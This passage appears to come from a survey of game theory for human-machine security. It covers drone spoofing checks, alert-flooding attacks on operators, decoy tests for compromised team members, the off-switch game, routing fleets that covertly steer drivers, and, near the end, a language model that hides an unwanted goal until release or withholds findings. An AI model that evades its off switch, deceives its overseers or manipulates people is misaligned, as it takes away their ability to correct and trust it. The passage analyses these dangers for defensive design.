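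The rule also depends on people noticing very small differences in payoff. When the vehicles are cautious 73.6% of the time, caution and aggression have equal payoffs, so people whose choices are noisy would split about evenly between them, and the risk would be about 103 per 100,000. A designer could leave a margin by making the vehicles cautious only 60% of the time. People's payoff would then be about 46 for caution and 30 for aggression, and if everyone responded by being cautious, the risk would be 90 per 100,000.

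No people took part in this study, but experiments support its main assumption. Zhang and colleagues report that, in the 2020 public-goods experiment, people exploited bots that always cooperated, and most eventually refused to cooperate with them. Ezaki and colleagues also cite evidence that people readily exploit machines they expect to cooperate.

Azaria argues in *Irrational, but Adaptive and Goal Oriented* that adding noise to a fixed model of people is not enough, because the model still leaves out how they adapt. For example, a vehicle that stops whenever someone seems about to cross a motorway may tempt more people to cross. Data on how people behaved before the machines arrived may therefore soon be out of date. One of Azaria's suggestions is to build the agent, test it on new people, update the model of their behaviour and repeat.

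### Defending a network against an attacker

When people protect a system, they have to judge how likely an attack is to succeed. They tend to treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. A common formula for this, due to Prelec, turns a true probability p into a perceived one:

w(p) = exp[−(−ln p)^γ]

At γ = 1 people perceive probabilities correctly, and lower values mean more distortion. At γ = 0.6, a 1% chance feels like 8% and a 90% chance feels like 77%.

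Such a distortion would change the result of the earlier anti-virus example, in which an infection cost 20 and the software cost 1. An owner with no unprotected neighbours had a 1% chance of infection and an expected loss of 0.2, so the software wasn't worth buying. With γ = 0.6, that loss would feel like 1.6, which is more than the software costs. Every honest owner would buy it, and liars could do no harm. Moscibroda and colleagues' results on the price of malice depend on people judging these risks correctly.

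Distortion can also lead people to protect the wrong things. Woods, Abdallah and colleagues (2021), in *Network defense and behavioral biases*, consider an attacker with two routes to a target. Each route has two links of its own, and both pass through one shared link. The defender has 24 units to divide among the five links, and x units stop an attack on a link with probability 1 − exp(−x/18.2). The attacker sees the defences and takes the weaker route. The possible allocations include:

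| Defender | Units on the shared link | Units on each other link | Chance of stopping the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceives probabilities correctly | 24 | 0 | 73% |
| Distorts them (γ = 0.6) | 18.96 | 1.26 | 69% |
| Spreads units evenly | 4.8 | 4.8 | 55% |

Someone who overrates small probabilities sees the first few units on a side link as more useful than they are. But this distortion does much less damage than spreading the units evenly.

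In *MORSHED*, Abdallah, Khalil and colleagues (2020) gave 145 students 24 units to defend each of two networks, with ten rounds on each and a cash prize for success. In a network with one critical link, only 27% allocated their units as someone who perceived probabilities correctly would. The other network had a link that wasn't worth defending at any value of the probability-weighting parameter γ, yet only 29% left it undefended. Students put slightly more on the critical link as they gained experience.

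In an experiment by Woods and colleagues, people who distorted probabilities more in a separate test also allocated their defences differently, even where the distortion should have made no difference. Some participants tried to stop the attacker as early as possible and others as late as possible, although the timing didn't affect the result.

Professionals may not follow the theory much more closely than students do. Abdallah and colleagues cite a review of 13 studies that compared the two groups. Nine found no difference in behaviour, and only one found that the professionals were closer to the theory.

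Attackers have their own biases, and a defender can use them. Kraus reports laboratory experiments in which people played the attacker and a program chose the defences. The program did better when it allowed for the attackers' imperfect rationality, whether they were novices or security experts. It also had an easier task than the negotiating agents, since each attacker made only one choice. But designers have less evidence about attackers, because most research on how people think about cybersecurity concerns defenders (Aggarwal, 2024).

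## When does a person in the control loop help against an attack?

A person who supervises a machine helps most when they can see something the attacker hasn't tampered with. A supervisor who sees only what the machine reports is likely to approve its mistakes. The attacker can also target the supervisor by deceiving them, overloading them or taking over the controls they use.

In human-in-the-loop control, a person on the designer's side supplies, approves or can override some of an automated system's decisions. Duke University's project page *Security-Aware Human-on-the-Loop CPS* uses "human-on-the-loop" for a supervisor who sets goals and steps in when the machine encounters an unfamiliar situation.

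### Four ways to include a person

The person may approve every action, watch and override, have their input blended with the machine's, or answer only when an alarm sounds. Each arrangement gives an attacker different openings:

| Arrangement | If the attacker deceives the machine | If the attacker deceives the person | If the attacker controls the channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person approves each action | Bad proposals reach the person, who may catch them | Bad actions go ahead and good ones stop | Forged approvals, or no approvals at all |
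| Person can override | Bad actions go ahead unless the person notices in time | The person stays idle or stops good actions | Overrides never arrive, or false ones do |
| Inputs are blended | The result shifts by the machine's weight | The result shifts by the person's weight | Either input can change on the way |
| Person answers alarms | No alarm sounds, so the person never looks | The person dismisses real alarms | Alarms disappear or multiply |

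Having a person approve each action gives the most protection against a deceived machine, but takes the most attention. The designer must also decide what the machine should do when no answer comes. An attacker who jams the channel can get bad actions through if the machine goes ahead, or halt the system if it waits.

### Checking a drone's camera against the map

Many drones navigate by satellite signals such as GPS. An attacker can "spoof" these by broadcasting false ones, so that the drone flies off course while its reported position stays on the planned path. In *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols* (Elfar, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), an operator compares the drone's live camera view with the map at its reported position. The camera shows where the drone really is, so a mismatch reveals the attack.

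In the model, the mission is a game on a grid. The drone moves to one of the eight neighbouring squares, and the attacker can shift its actual direction by at most one step, so a drone trying to move north goes north, north-east or north-west. A bigger deviation would set off the automatic detectors, but small ones add up. After six moves north, the drone could be as many as six squares to either side of its reported position.

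The attacker knows the drone's true position, but the drone doesn't. In an ordinary game model, the best plan could depend on the true position, and the drone couldn't follow such a plan in flight. Elfar and colleagues avoid this with a delayed-action game, formalized in *Security-Aware Synthesis Using Delayed-Action Games* (2019). The model stores the drone's moves and plays the attacker's replies only when the operator makes a check. Until then, the attacker's moves don't exist in the model, so the plan can't use them. A successful check corrects the reported position and starts a new stage. If a check fails, the drone can move on or request another.

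The best time for a check depends on how likely the operator is to get it right. To predict this, the researchers showed people 100 pairs of locations and asked how similar they looked. They then trained a model to predict the answers from terrain, roads and landmarks. A check is most useful where the drone's expected location looks different from the places an attacker could have sent it.

The software then builds the protocol in four steps:

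1. For each number of moves before the next check, it looks for the path with the best chance of avoiding hazards, reaching a checkpoint and passing the check, whatever the attacker does.
2. It discards paths whose chance of success is too low.
3. It repeats the search from every square where the next stage could begin.
4. It calculates the lowest chance of reaching the target with a given number of checks.

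In a test mission on a 10 × 10 grid, waiting longer before the first check reduced the operator's guaranteed chance of being right. Frequent checks, however, take up more of the operator's time. A first check after six moves was a good compromise, with a smaller detour than nearby options and almost the same accuracy as a check after seven or eight. The software could guarantee a nonzero chance of reaching the target against the worst attack only if the mission included more than four checks. The guarantee assumes that the attacker does nothing before the first check.

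### How well operators did

Elfar and colleagues tested the checks on 36 people, who supervised simulated drones in one mission with a low workload and one with a high workload. They made 641 checks:

| What operators compared | Share of checks | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Road patterns | 59.3% | 15.0% |
| Terrain | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| Landmarks | 17.0% | 19.3% |

Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019), in *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, identified two main patterns in how operators tried to detect an attack. Overall, the operators were wrong about 17% of the time, with no significant difference in accuracy between the two patterns. There may therefore be little to gain from making every operator follow the same procedure.

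A smaller evaluation tested whether the planned paths make checks easier. People saw a picture of the target and two pictures of places where an attacked drone might end up, one from the shortest path and one from the safest. They had to say which was harder to confuse with the target. One group chose the safest path's picture more often, as the software predicted. Another group showed no clear preference and said they'd had no time to look at both pictures, which suggests that time pressure can cancel the benefit of a well-planned check.

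The model leaves out workload and skill, and assumes that repeating a check doesn't change its chance of success. In practice, an operator who mistakes one road junction for another may well do so again a minute later. Moving the drone before asking again would be safer.

A program can also make this check. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) cites DeepSIM, a system that detects spoofing by matching images from satellites, which automates much the same comparison. The check works because the attack on the position signal leaves the camera untouched. If the attacker could also replace the video with footage from the planned route, neither a person nor a program would detect a mismatch.

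### The off-switch game

Suppose finishing a drone's mission is worth 10, losing the drone is worth −100, and the planned flight has a 5% chance of ending in that loss. Flying without asking a supervisor is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 on average, and cancelling the flight is worth 0. A supervisor who always knew which flights to stop would raise the average to 9.5.

This is an example of the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, use to study when a machine has a reason to let a person stop it. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to serve the person, but it is unsure of the action's value U to them. If the person allows the action with probability π(U), the gain from waiting is

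E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E means the average over the robot's uncertainty. A rational person allows the action only when U is positive. Waiting is then never worse than the robot's other choices, and it is strictly better if U could be either positive or negative.

The gain comes entirely from the link between the person's decision and the action's value. If the drone's supervisor approved half of all flights at random, asking would be worth 2.25, less than the 4.5 from flying without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the child an off switch, because the child's choice would give little information about whether the car was driving badly.

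A robot that is certain of U can only lose value by waiting for an imperfect person. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that when the person isn't fully rational, a robot will keep its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

Asking a person for approval can be a mistake if they lack information, even if they are rational. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) describes an assistant with a program for deleting files. The user knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version the program works with. If the assistant asks "Shall I run it?", the user has to answer without knowing whether the program is compatible. The best joint plan can therefore have the assistant sometimes act without asking. An attacker could create the same problem by hiding evidence from the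 supervisor.

### When the attacker can capture the override

Now suppose that, with probability k, the attacker controls the drone supervisor's answer and uses it to approve every bad flight and block every good one. Asking an otherwise perfect supervisor is then worth 9.5(1 − k) − 5k, which is more than 4.5 only if k is below about 34%.

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) uses the same kind of calculation for a defending agent that faces an adversary and can ask a person for help. The person picks the best option with probability p and the worst one otherwise. The paper treats the bad choices as human irrationality, but they also fit the case where the attacker controls the override.

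An attacker does more harm than ordinary human error because the attacker makes wrong decisions on purpose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the same type of formula as quantal response to model a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. Such a person might block 12% of the good flights, worth 10 each, but would almost never approve one that would lose 100, whereas an attacker would approve exactly those losing flights.

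A full condition for asking also has to include the supervisor's own errors and the delay. Let

- q be the chance that the machine's plan is bad
- G be the value of a good plan and L the loss from a bad one
- m be the chance that an honest supervisor approves a bad plan, and f the chance that they block a good one
- k be the chance that the attacker controls the answer
- d be the cost of the delay and the supervisor's attention

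If k is independent of whether the plan is bad, the machine should ask when

(1 − k)[(1 − q)(1 − f)G − qmL] − kqL − d > max[(1 − q)G − qL, 0]

The left side is the value of asking, and the right side is the value of acting alone or stopping, whichever is higher. A compromised machine can raise q, the probability of a bad plan. If the machine is compromised with probability c, always proposes a bad plan when compromised, and otherwise proposes one with probability e, then q = c + (1 − c)e.

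For the drone, take G = 10, L = 100 and d = 1, and let both kinds of human error be 17%, as in the experiment:

| Chance that the attacker controls the answer | Ask if the chance of a bad plan is between |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2% and 28.9% |
| 10% | 4.6% and 19.7% |
| 30% | 8.3% and 10.1% |
| Above 33% | Never ask |

The drone should fly on without asking below each range and turn back above it. A person is therefore most useful when an attack seems moderately likely to the machine. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies machines that learn this kind of rule. The machine chooses whether to act or ask, while the person chooses whether to oversee it. The machine learns to ask when the risk is high and act alone when it is safe.

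The table assumes that the attacker captures the machine and the override independently. Suppose each has a 5% chance of capture, and an honest machine's plan is bad 2% of the time. With independent captures, asking the supervisor raises the average value of a flight from 2.4 to 4.9. If one break-in always captures both, asking lowers it to 1.4, because the supervisor's answer is false whenever the machine is captured. An engineer may therefore gain more from putting the override on a separate network than from training the supervisor to make fewer mistakes.

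### Hiding a real attack among false alarms

An attacker who can't deceive a supervisor may still be able to overload them with alerts. In *RADAMS*, Huang and Zhu (2021) describe an attacker who repeatedly tries to log in to a database with wrong passwords while slowly changing the temperature of a nuclear reactor. The failed logins set off so many alerts that the operators miss the one about the temperature. Huang and Zhu call this an informational denial-of-service attack.

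Showing operators fewer alerts can help them catch more attacks. Suppose alerts arrive at random, one every 10 seconds on average, and each takes 20 seconds to inspect. The operator drops the current inspection whenever a new alert appears. The software can hide the next m alerts so that the operator has longer to finish. In Huang and Zhu's model, the chance of finishing is

e⁻ʳ(1 + r + r²/2! + … + rᵐ/m!)

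where r is the inspection time divided by the average gap between alerts, here 2. If real attacks are spread evenly among the alerts, and the operator recognizes one whenever they finish inspecting it, the results are:

| Alerts hidden after each one shown | Chance of finishing an inspection | Share of real attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 14% |
| 1 | 41% | 20% |
| 2 | 68% | 23% |
| 3 | 86% | 21% |
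| 4 | 95% | 19% |

The operator catches the most attacks when the software shows one alert in three. If the software could tell when an inspection had ended, it could hold back all alerts until then. The operator would then catch 33% of attacks, but urgent alerts would also have to wait.

An attacker who learned either rule could send a harmless alert first and the real attack just after it, while the software was hiding new alerts. Showing each alert with probability one half would prevent this. The operator would then catch about 18% of attacks, fewer than under the fixed rule but more than when every alert appears.

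Huang and Zhu's system makes some alerts less noticeable, for example by removing the sound, and leaves them in a queue for later. It learns how many alerts to play down from the operator's past responses and each alert's source and apparent importance. In simulations, it reduced the expected loss by 16% to 20%, depending on the type of alert. The simulated operators worked less efficiently when many alerts arrived, in line with psychological research on stress, but no real operators took part.

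Playing down alerts no longer reduced the loss when false attacks cost the attacker a tenth as much as real ones and made up over 80% of the total. When false attacks cost half as much as real ones, the attacker did best with a roughly equal mix of the two. Making false alarms harder to trigger, perhaps by limiting login attempts, would therefore help the operator as well as the database.

### Testing the team with decoy tasks

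The deferral condition requires an estimate of who may be compromised. In *DASH*, Wan, Yoon and colleagues (2025) try to detect compromised team members by giving them decoy tasks whose answers a secure command centre already knows. Their simulated team has ground vehicles that photograph objects, an AI agent that classifies the pictures and a human analyst who helps with uncertain ones. For example, a vehicle might have to photograph a planted object, or the analyst might get a picture that has already been verified.

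DASH also blends the analyst's judgement with the AI's. The AI divides its belief among the possible classes and leaves a remainder u for uncertainty. If u is above 0.25, it asks the analyst for a probability for each class and calculates

final probability = AI's belief + u × analyst's probability

Suppose the AI gives 0.5 to "car" and 0.1 to "truck", which leaves u = 0.4 unassigned. The analyst is 90% sure it is a truck and gives the other 10% to "car". The final probabilities are 0.54 for "car" and 0.46 for "truck", so the AI's answer stands. This limits both the harm a deceived analyst can do and how far an honest one can correct a compromised AI. If an attacker makes the AI confidently wrong, u stays below 0.25, so the analyst never gets the question.

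The decoys are meant to expose such an AI. Each member has a trust score, which depends on how often their results match the team's consensus:

trust = (matching tasks + 10)/(all tasks + 10) × e^(−0.001t)

Here t is the number of tasks since the last reset. A score below 0.3 triggers a decoy. If the member passes, its score returns to 1. If it fails, the command centre reinstalls the vehicle's software, retrains the AI or replaces the analyst.

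By this formula, a compromised member whose results never match the consensus gets a decoy after 23 tasks. One whose results fail to match only a quarter of the time gets a decoy after about 920 tasks, not much sooner than the 1,204 for a member with a perfect record. An AI with a hidden flaw that affects only certain pictures might also pass the decoy, and would then regain full trust. Sending some decoys at random, whatever the trust score, would shorten these delays.

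Wan and colleagues tested DASH in 100 simulations for each of four designs, with no real vehicles or analysts. They assumed that an attempted attack succeeds 30% of the time against a vehicle, 10% against the AI and 5% against the analyst. The paper gives different figures for DASH's mission success under the heaviest attacks, from about 60% to 80%, while a team with no defences succeeded less than 10% of the time.

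The decoys helped DASH complete more missions. In a test with moderately frequent attacks and highly vulnerable members, DASH completed over 80% of missions. A version that shared information the same way but acted on low trust scores without using decoys completed about 60%. One likely reason is that when the AI and the analyst disagree, both lose trust, and a decoy can help show which of them is at fault.

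The simulations don't show how often honest analysts would fail decoys. If honest analysts made mistakes on decoys as often as the drone operators did on their checks, about one in six would fail a given decoy, and DASH would replace them. A designer could require two or three failures before replacing anyone, but a compromised analyst would then stay in place longer.

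## Who bears the cost when machines steer people, and will people accept it?

Who loses out depends on whether the machines can use the attacked server. If they can, the jobs they run wait there so that everyone else's can finish sooner. The owners of those jobs would do better to take them back from the machines, so the arrangement fails when owners are free to leave. If the machines can't use the attacked server and instead crowd another one to keep people away, people wait longer. That arrangement can last because people have nowhere else to go, which is also the main objection to it.

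### Splitting the delay by owner

Brown judges the machines mainly by the average delay over all jobs. Dividing the loads in that model by owner is a new calculation, and gives these delays for an attack of strength 1:

| | People's jobs | Machine-run jobs | All jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two servers, everyone selfish | 1.5 | – | 1.5 |
| Two servers, machines run 0.75 of 2 units and can use both | 1.25 | 1.75 | 1.4375 |
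| Three servers, attacked one closed to machines | 1.333 | 1.333 | 1.333 |
| The same, with machines leading | 1.417 | 1.271 | 1.319 |

With two servers, each person's job saves 0.25 and each machine-run job loses 0.25. The average falls only because the people have more jobs.

With three servers, the leader's jobs on server 2 wait as long as people's jobs do. But more than half of the leader's jobs are on server 3, which people can't use, and wait only 1.167. People's jobs each wait 0.083 longer, while the leader's jobs wait 0.0625 less on average.

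The result also depends on the fleet's objective. *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (Psarou, Rams and colleagues, 2026) simulated traffic on the real street networks of Ingolstadt and Provins. When 40% of drivers in Ingolstadt switched to autonomous vehicles that learned to minimize their own travel times, everyone else's trips became 1.7% longer. When the vehicles also counted the delay they caused others, the increase was 1.1%, and the vehicles' own trips became shorter. Giving this delay too much weight made the vehicles and the whole system slower.

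A fleet can therefore gain from some concern for others, though a single vehicle might still do better by turning selfish. The simulation also fixed the human drivers' habits before the vehicles arrived, so people could not reroute in response.

*Social impact of CAVs* (2024) likewise finds that even a modest fleet of connected autonomous vehicles (CAVs) can leave human drivers worse off if it minimizes its own total travel time. *Equilibria in routing games with connected autonomous vehicles may not be strong* (2025) finds in simulations that self-interested CAVs can form exclusive clubs to coordinate their routes, which can lengthen trips for human drivers and for CAVs outside the club.

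### Why owners would leave

Suppose the owners in the two-server example can take their jobs back at any time. A machine-run job waits 1.75 on the attacked server and would wait 1.25 on the other, so every owner wants to leave. They keep leaving until the machines have only 0.5 units, too few to make a difference, and everyone waits 1.5 again.

The designer could instead recruit a larger pool of jobs and rotate them, so that members take turns on the attacked server. At any moment, 0.75 units still have to be there. If the pool has r units, and r is at least 0.75, its members wait 1.25 + 0.375/r on average:

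| Units in the pool, out of 2 | Members' average delay | Delay for someone outside |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1.625 | 1.25 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1.4375 | 1.25 |

The pool must have more than 1.5 units, or 75% of all jobs, for its members to be better off than if everyone were selfish. This is twice the share the machines need to reach the best placement. Even if everybody joins, a single member who leaves cuts their own delay from 1.4375 to 1.25.

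### Taking turns on the slow road

*Wardropian Cycles make traffic assignment both optimal and fair by eliminating price-of-anarchy* (Hoffmann, Bujak and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rotation scheme for whole cities. In its simplest example, three drivers each take 5 minutes when they choose their own routes. A coordinator could send two of them on a 3-minute route and the third on a 6-minute one, for an average of 4 minutes. If they take turns on the slower route, each driver averages 4 minutes over three days.

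A cycle like this always exists for drivers who share a start and a destination. The coordinator lists one place on a route for each driver and moves everyone to the next place on the list each day. After as many days as there are drivers, everyone has had every place once.

Many cycles can be shorter. Suppose 18 drivers use three routes, with 4 drivers on a 15-minute route, 6 on a 14-minute route and 8 on a 9-minute route. The average is 12 minutes, and the basic cycle takes 18 days. Each route has an even number of drivers, so the coordinator can move drivers two places a day and finish in nine days. Alternatively, eight drivers can alternate between the 15-minute and 9-minute routes, averaging 12 minutes over each two-day period, while the other ten follow a five-day cycle. Finding such splits is NP-hard in general.

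Hoffmann and colleagues therefore also suggest a simpler rule that gives the fastest routes each day to the drivers who have lost the most time so far. The rule can cope with changing traffic, but may never make the averages exactly equal.

They tested both methods on 2,078 pairs of starts and destinations in Barcelona. Half of the shortened cycles took no more than 11 days, but 5% took over 90 and the longest took 777. With the simpler rule, their measure of inequality fell to 16% of its first-day level after five days and 7% after ten. The paper reports a total travel-time saving of 3%, or 670 vehicle-hours, but its totals imply about 2%, or 490 vehicle-hours. In all five cities they studied, the possible saving was at most about 4%.

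Rotation can't make everyone better off, because it only spreads losses among people who make the same trip. For 17.5% of the origin-destination pairs in Barcelona, the average trip takes longer under the best plan for the city than when drivers choose for themselves. Hoffmann and colleagues propose a rule that no pair's average trip may become longer in this way, but leave open how to calculate the best plan under that rule.

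The scheme also needs people to comply. Hoffmann and colleagues admit that a driver can gain by disobeying for a day, but argue that punishment is optional because members do better than they would if everyone went back to choosing selfishly. That comparison is wrong for someone considering leaving alone, since the others would keep rotating. They mention expulsion as one punishment, but in the server example it would be a reward because outsiders always get the faster server. Expulsion works as a threat only if expelled members lose access to something, or if the whole scheme ends when people leave.

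An attack may end before everyone has had a turn, so the coordinator would need to record who lost time and favour them during the next attack.

### Compulsion and payment

An organization that owns all the machine-run jobs can keep them on the slow server. This is reasonable if, for example, the jobs are overnight backups and the people are its own staff. Hoffmann and colleagues expect the public to reject similar orders on the roads and opt out.

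The alternative is to pay members to stay. Suppose people mind a unit of money as much as a unit of delay. In the two-server example, a fee of 0.15 on each unit of people's jobs would cover members' loss of 0.25. But members would still want to leave, because their delay minus the payment would be 1.5, while outsiders' delay plus the fee would be only 1.4. To remove the temptation, the fee has to rise to 0.1875 and the payment to 0.3125, which brings both groups to 1.4375.

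This fee has to be compulsory, like the tolls discussed earlier, because people get the faster server whether or not they pay. If the designer pays members without charging anyone, each unit on the attacked server needs a payment of 0.5. The total cost is 0.375, three times the value of the delay saved. Hoffmann and colleagues also object to charging for faster routes because rich drivers could buy priority. They think non-monetary credits would fit better with taking turns.

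### Keeping members by making the roads worse

People may stay in a fleet for other reasons, such as being able to work during the trip. In *Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos*, Jamróz, Kucharski and Watling (2025) give each driver a factor that compares a minute in the fleet with a minute of driving. A factor of 0.8 means that ten minutes in the fleet feels like eight minutes of driving.

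In one of the paper's examples, the travel time on road A is 1 plus twice its share of the traffic, and on road B it is 2 plus its share. When drivers choose selfishly, every trip takes 2.33. The best plan splits drivers evenly, so that A takes 2, B takes 2.5 and the average is 2.25. Members who take turns on the two roads average 2.25, but someone who leaves the plan can always use A, which takes 2. Members therefore stay only if their factor is at most 8/9, the ratio of 2 to 2.25. If everyone's factor is 1, the paper concludes that the plan "is bound to fail" unless people believe that leaving would end it.

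The operator can do better by always sending the drivers who mind least along the slower road. If half the drivers have a factor of 1 and the other half have a factor of 0.8 or less, the operator can always send the first half along A and the second half along B. Nobody then gains by leaving, even though the two groups have very different trips.

An operator that only wants more members may choose a harmful plan. Suppose there are two identical roads, each taking 1 plus its share of the traffic. To 90% of drivers, an automated trip feels 0.7 times as long as it is. The other 10% dislike automated driving, and to them it feels 1.3 times as long. Each day, the operator picks a road at random, sends the 90% along it and sends the 10% along the other. The trip feels like 0.7 × 1.9 = 1.33 to the 90% and 1.3 × 1.1 = 1.43 to the 10%. Nobody leaves, because a driver who did couldn't tell which road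 would be crowded and would average 1.5. But the average trip takes 1.82 in real time, 21% longer than if the traffic had split evenly.

In *Randomized routing strategies of fleets of CAVs may prove market efficient*, Jamróz, Gorczyca and Kucharski (2026) simulated 200 drivers who could join or leave fleets each day. An operator with no rivals gained more members by randomizing its routing than by following the best plan for traffic. If one of two competing fleets randomized, the other couldn't remain competitive by following that plan.

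They propose that the city pay operators partly for membership and partly for keeping everyone's average travel time low. When the two parts had about equal weight, randomizing no longer gave a clear advantage. This suggests that such payments can discourage deliberate disruption. But the simulated roads were identical, so the best plan never required anyone to take a slower road, and the result is not evidence that the payments can persuade drivers to accept a sacrifice.

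### Lying to your own agent

An operator that gives the slow road to the people who mind delay least has to learn how much each person minds it. People can get the fast road by exaggerating, and if they all exaggerate, the operator can't tell who minds least.

People can benefit from lying to a software agent even when it works only for them. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies people who each enter their goals into an agent. The agents then play the same game many times, and each learns to meet the goals it received about as well as if it had made the best single choice every time. Entering a false goal can help a user because the other agents respond to what the user's agent does, and their behaviour can change in the user's favour.

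In one of their games, two firms each decide how much to produce. The market price is 1 minus their total output, and each unit costs either firm 1/2 to make. Each firm tells its agent a production cost, and the agents settle into the equilibrium for the costs they were told:

| Costs the firms declare | Outputs | Price | Firms' true profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1/2 (the truth) | 1/6 and 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/36 and 1/36 |
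| 3/8 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/32 and 1/64 |
| Both 2/5 | 1/5 and 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/50 and 1/50 |

In the second row, the first firm understates its cost, so its agent produces more than is profitable against the other firm's original output. The other firm's agent learns to produce less, and the first firm's profit rises. The first firm earns the same profit as a Stackelberg leader would, because the lie commits its agent to a high output.

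The other firm can do the same. When both declare 2/5, neither gains by changing its declaration, but each earns less than if both had told the truth. Customers benefit from the lower price.

Misreporting doesn't always hurt the users as a group. Kolumbus and Nisan give another game where it leaves both users better off, and a class of games where both get the same result as if they had reported honestly. In a companion paper on repeated auctions, they find that users of learning agents gain by misreporting in second-price auctions, where honest bidding is normally best. A rule designed to reward honesty can therefore stop doing so when agents replace people.

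Kolumbus and Nisan don't study congestion, but their argument suggests who might try this on shared servers. A company that supplies a third of the jobs might gain by influencing other agents, but the owner of one small job can't, because one job is too small to affect them. Small owners have a reason to lie mainly when the fleet gives faster service to those who say they need it.

### Traffic management or manipulation?

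In the three-server example, Brown thinks the leader is justified in deliberately slowing server 2 to benefit the whole system, but warns that people can get much worse service.

Road authorities already slow some drivers to help others. Ramp meters are traffic lights that hold cars back before they join a motorway. In autumn 2000, Minnesota switched off 430 of them around Minneapolis and St Paul to test their effect. According to the *Twin Cities Metro Area Ramp Meter Study*, motorway traffic slowed and most people thought conditions had got worse. Cambridge Systematics' *Twin Cities Ramp Meter Evaluation* found that crashes rose by 26%.

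*Ramp Meters on Trial* found that the meters on Route 169 made trips of more than three exits faster but shorter trips slower. Still, the U.S. Department of Transportation reports that support for a complete shutdown fell from 21% of commuters in 2000 to about 14% in 2001, and attributes the drop to limits the state put on waiting times. This is the best evidence that people will tolerate some delay for the common good, at least when they can see the benefit and the delay is limited.

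The case against hidden steering draws on *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), which proposes examining whether a system has an incentive to change people's behaviour, intends to change it, does so covertly, and causes harm. Brown's leader has an incentive, because its success depends on where people go. It also plans how crowding server 2 will change their choices, which fits the definition of intent in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023). The leader's steering leaves people worse off. They can see the delay, but they aren't told that the leader caused it on purpose.

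Influence can be manipulative without being hidden. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* gives the example of guilt trips and treats covertness as only a rough guide to manipulation. So defenders can't rule out manipulation just by answering that the leader tells no lies and that people respond sensibly to a real delay.

Some of these plans work even when people know about them. A ramp meter works in full view of drivers. Brown's leader could also announce its plan without weakening it, because server 2 would still be slow and people would still have reason to avoid it. A designer therefore has little excuse for keeping such a plan secret. The operator that randomizes its routes, however, depends on secrecy. If it announced the crowded road each morning, independent drivers would take the other one, and its reluctant members could leave and do the same.

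People in the three-server example can't avoid the leader's crowding by moving to server 3, so their continued use of the system doesn't show that they consent. The designer may also have a better option, which is to let a third of the machine-run jobs use the attacked server. As described earlier, this gives the lowest possible average delay. The people's delay falls to 1.167, and the machine-run jobs wait 1.333 on average, the same as without a leader. If those jobs took turns, nobody would lose, although their owners would again have a reason to leave. Crowding people out is therefore hard to defend unless there is a good reason to keep machines off the attacked server.

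The remaining disagreement is about who gains. Drivers held at a ramp may benefit from the meters on a longer trip another day. In Brown's example, the people always lose and the owners of machine-run jobs always gain, so a company could present a benefit to its own customers as protection for everyone. The company could answer this objection by sharing the gain. If people value money and delay equally, a payment of about 0.042 from each unit of machine-run jobs would fully compensate them and still leave the owners about 0.021 per unit better off.

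## Do these rules carry over to language-model agents?

Some of the design ideas carry over, but the guarantees don't. Brown's schedulers minimize the average delay because someone programmed that objective into them. The designer of a language-model agent can only train it and give it written instructions, and the agent may read text that an attacker wrote. This undermines three assumptions behind the formal models: that the designer knows each agent's objective, that an agent always makes the same choice in the same situation, and that every agent is clearly either honest or compromised.

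### An objective the designer can't install

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) uses a framework from economics. In a principal-agent problem, one party (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent), who knows more about the work and may want something different. The agent may hide information, like a seller who doesn't mention that a used car is faulty, or hide actions, like an employee who slacks off unseen. A language model would hide information if it concealed an unwanted goal until its developer had released the model, and it would hide an action if it later withheld something it had found during a task.

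Rauba and colleagues argue that supervisors can't solve this just by watching everything. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached a decision, and a supervisor who had to read all the agents' work would gain little from delegating it.

Economists usually suggest changing the payoffs. In one of the paper's examples, a mine owner can't see whether a worker makes an effort. Effort raises the chance of finding $2,000 of gold rather than $500 from one third to two thirds. The worker makes no effort on a fixed wage, and the owner's expected profit is $1,000. A $100 bonus for the larger find makes effort worthwhile for the worker and raises the owner's expected profit to about $1,433.

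It's unclear what would serve as the bonus for a language model. A drone programmed to maximize a payoff will respond when the designer changes that payoff, but a promise of reward in a prompt is only more text. Rauba and colleagues admit that the idea of a contract is poorly defined for language models. They defend treating the agents as rational on the grounds that developers train them to optimize objectives. But a model may not pursue its training objective in every new situation, and experiments show that wording can change its choices even when the payoffs stay the same.

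Mechanism design can also restrict what agents are able to do. This doesn't require the designer to know what they want.

### The same game in different words

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, tested whether language models make choices that are good for everyone involved. They used GPT-5.1 to turn a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 scenarios, such as two countries deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. Each scenario is a game with two players and two choices. Fifteen models played against copies of themselves:

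| Game | What makes it difficult | Scenarios | Best total outcome reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Each player gains by not cooperating, whatever the other does | 490 | 47% |
| Chicken | Each wants the other to give way, but the result is terrible if neither does | 379 | 77% |
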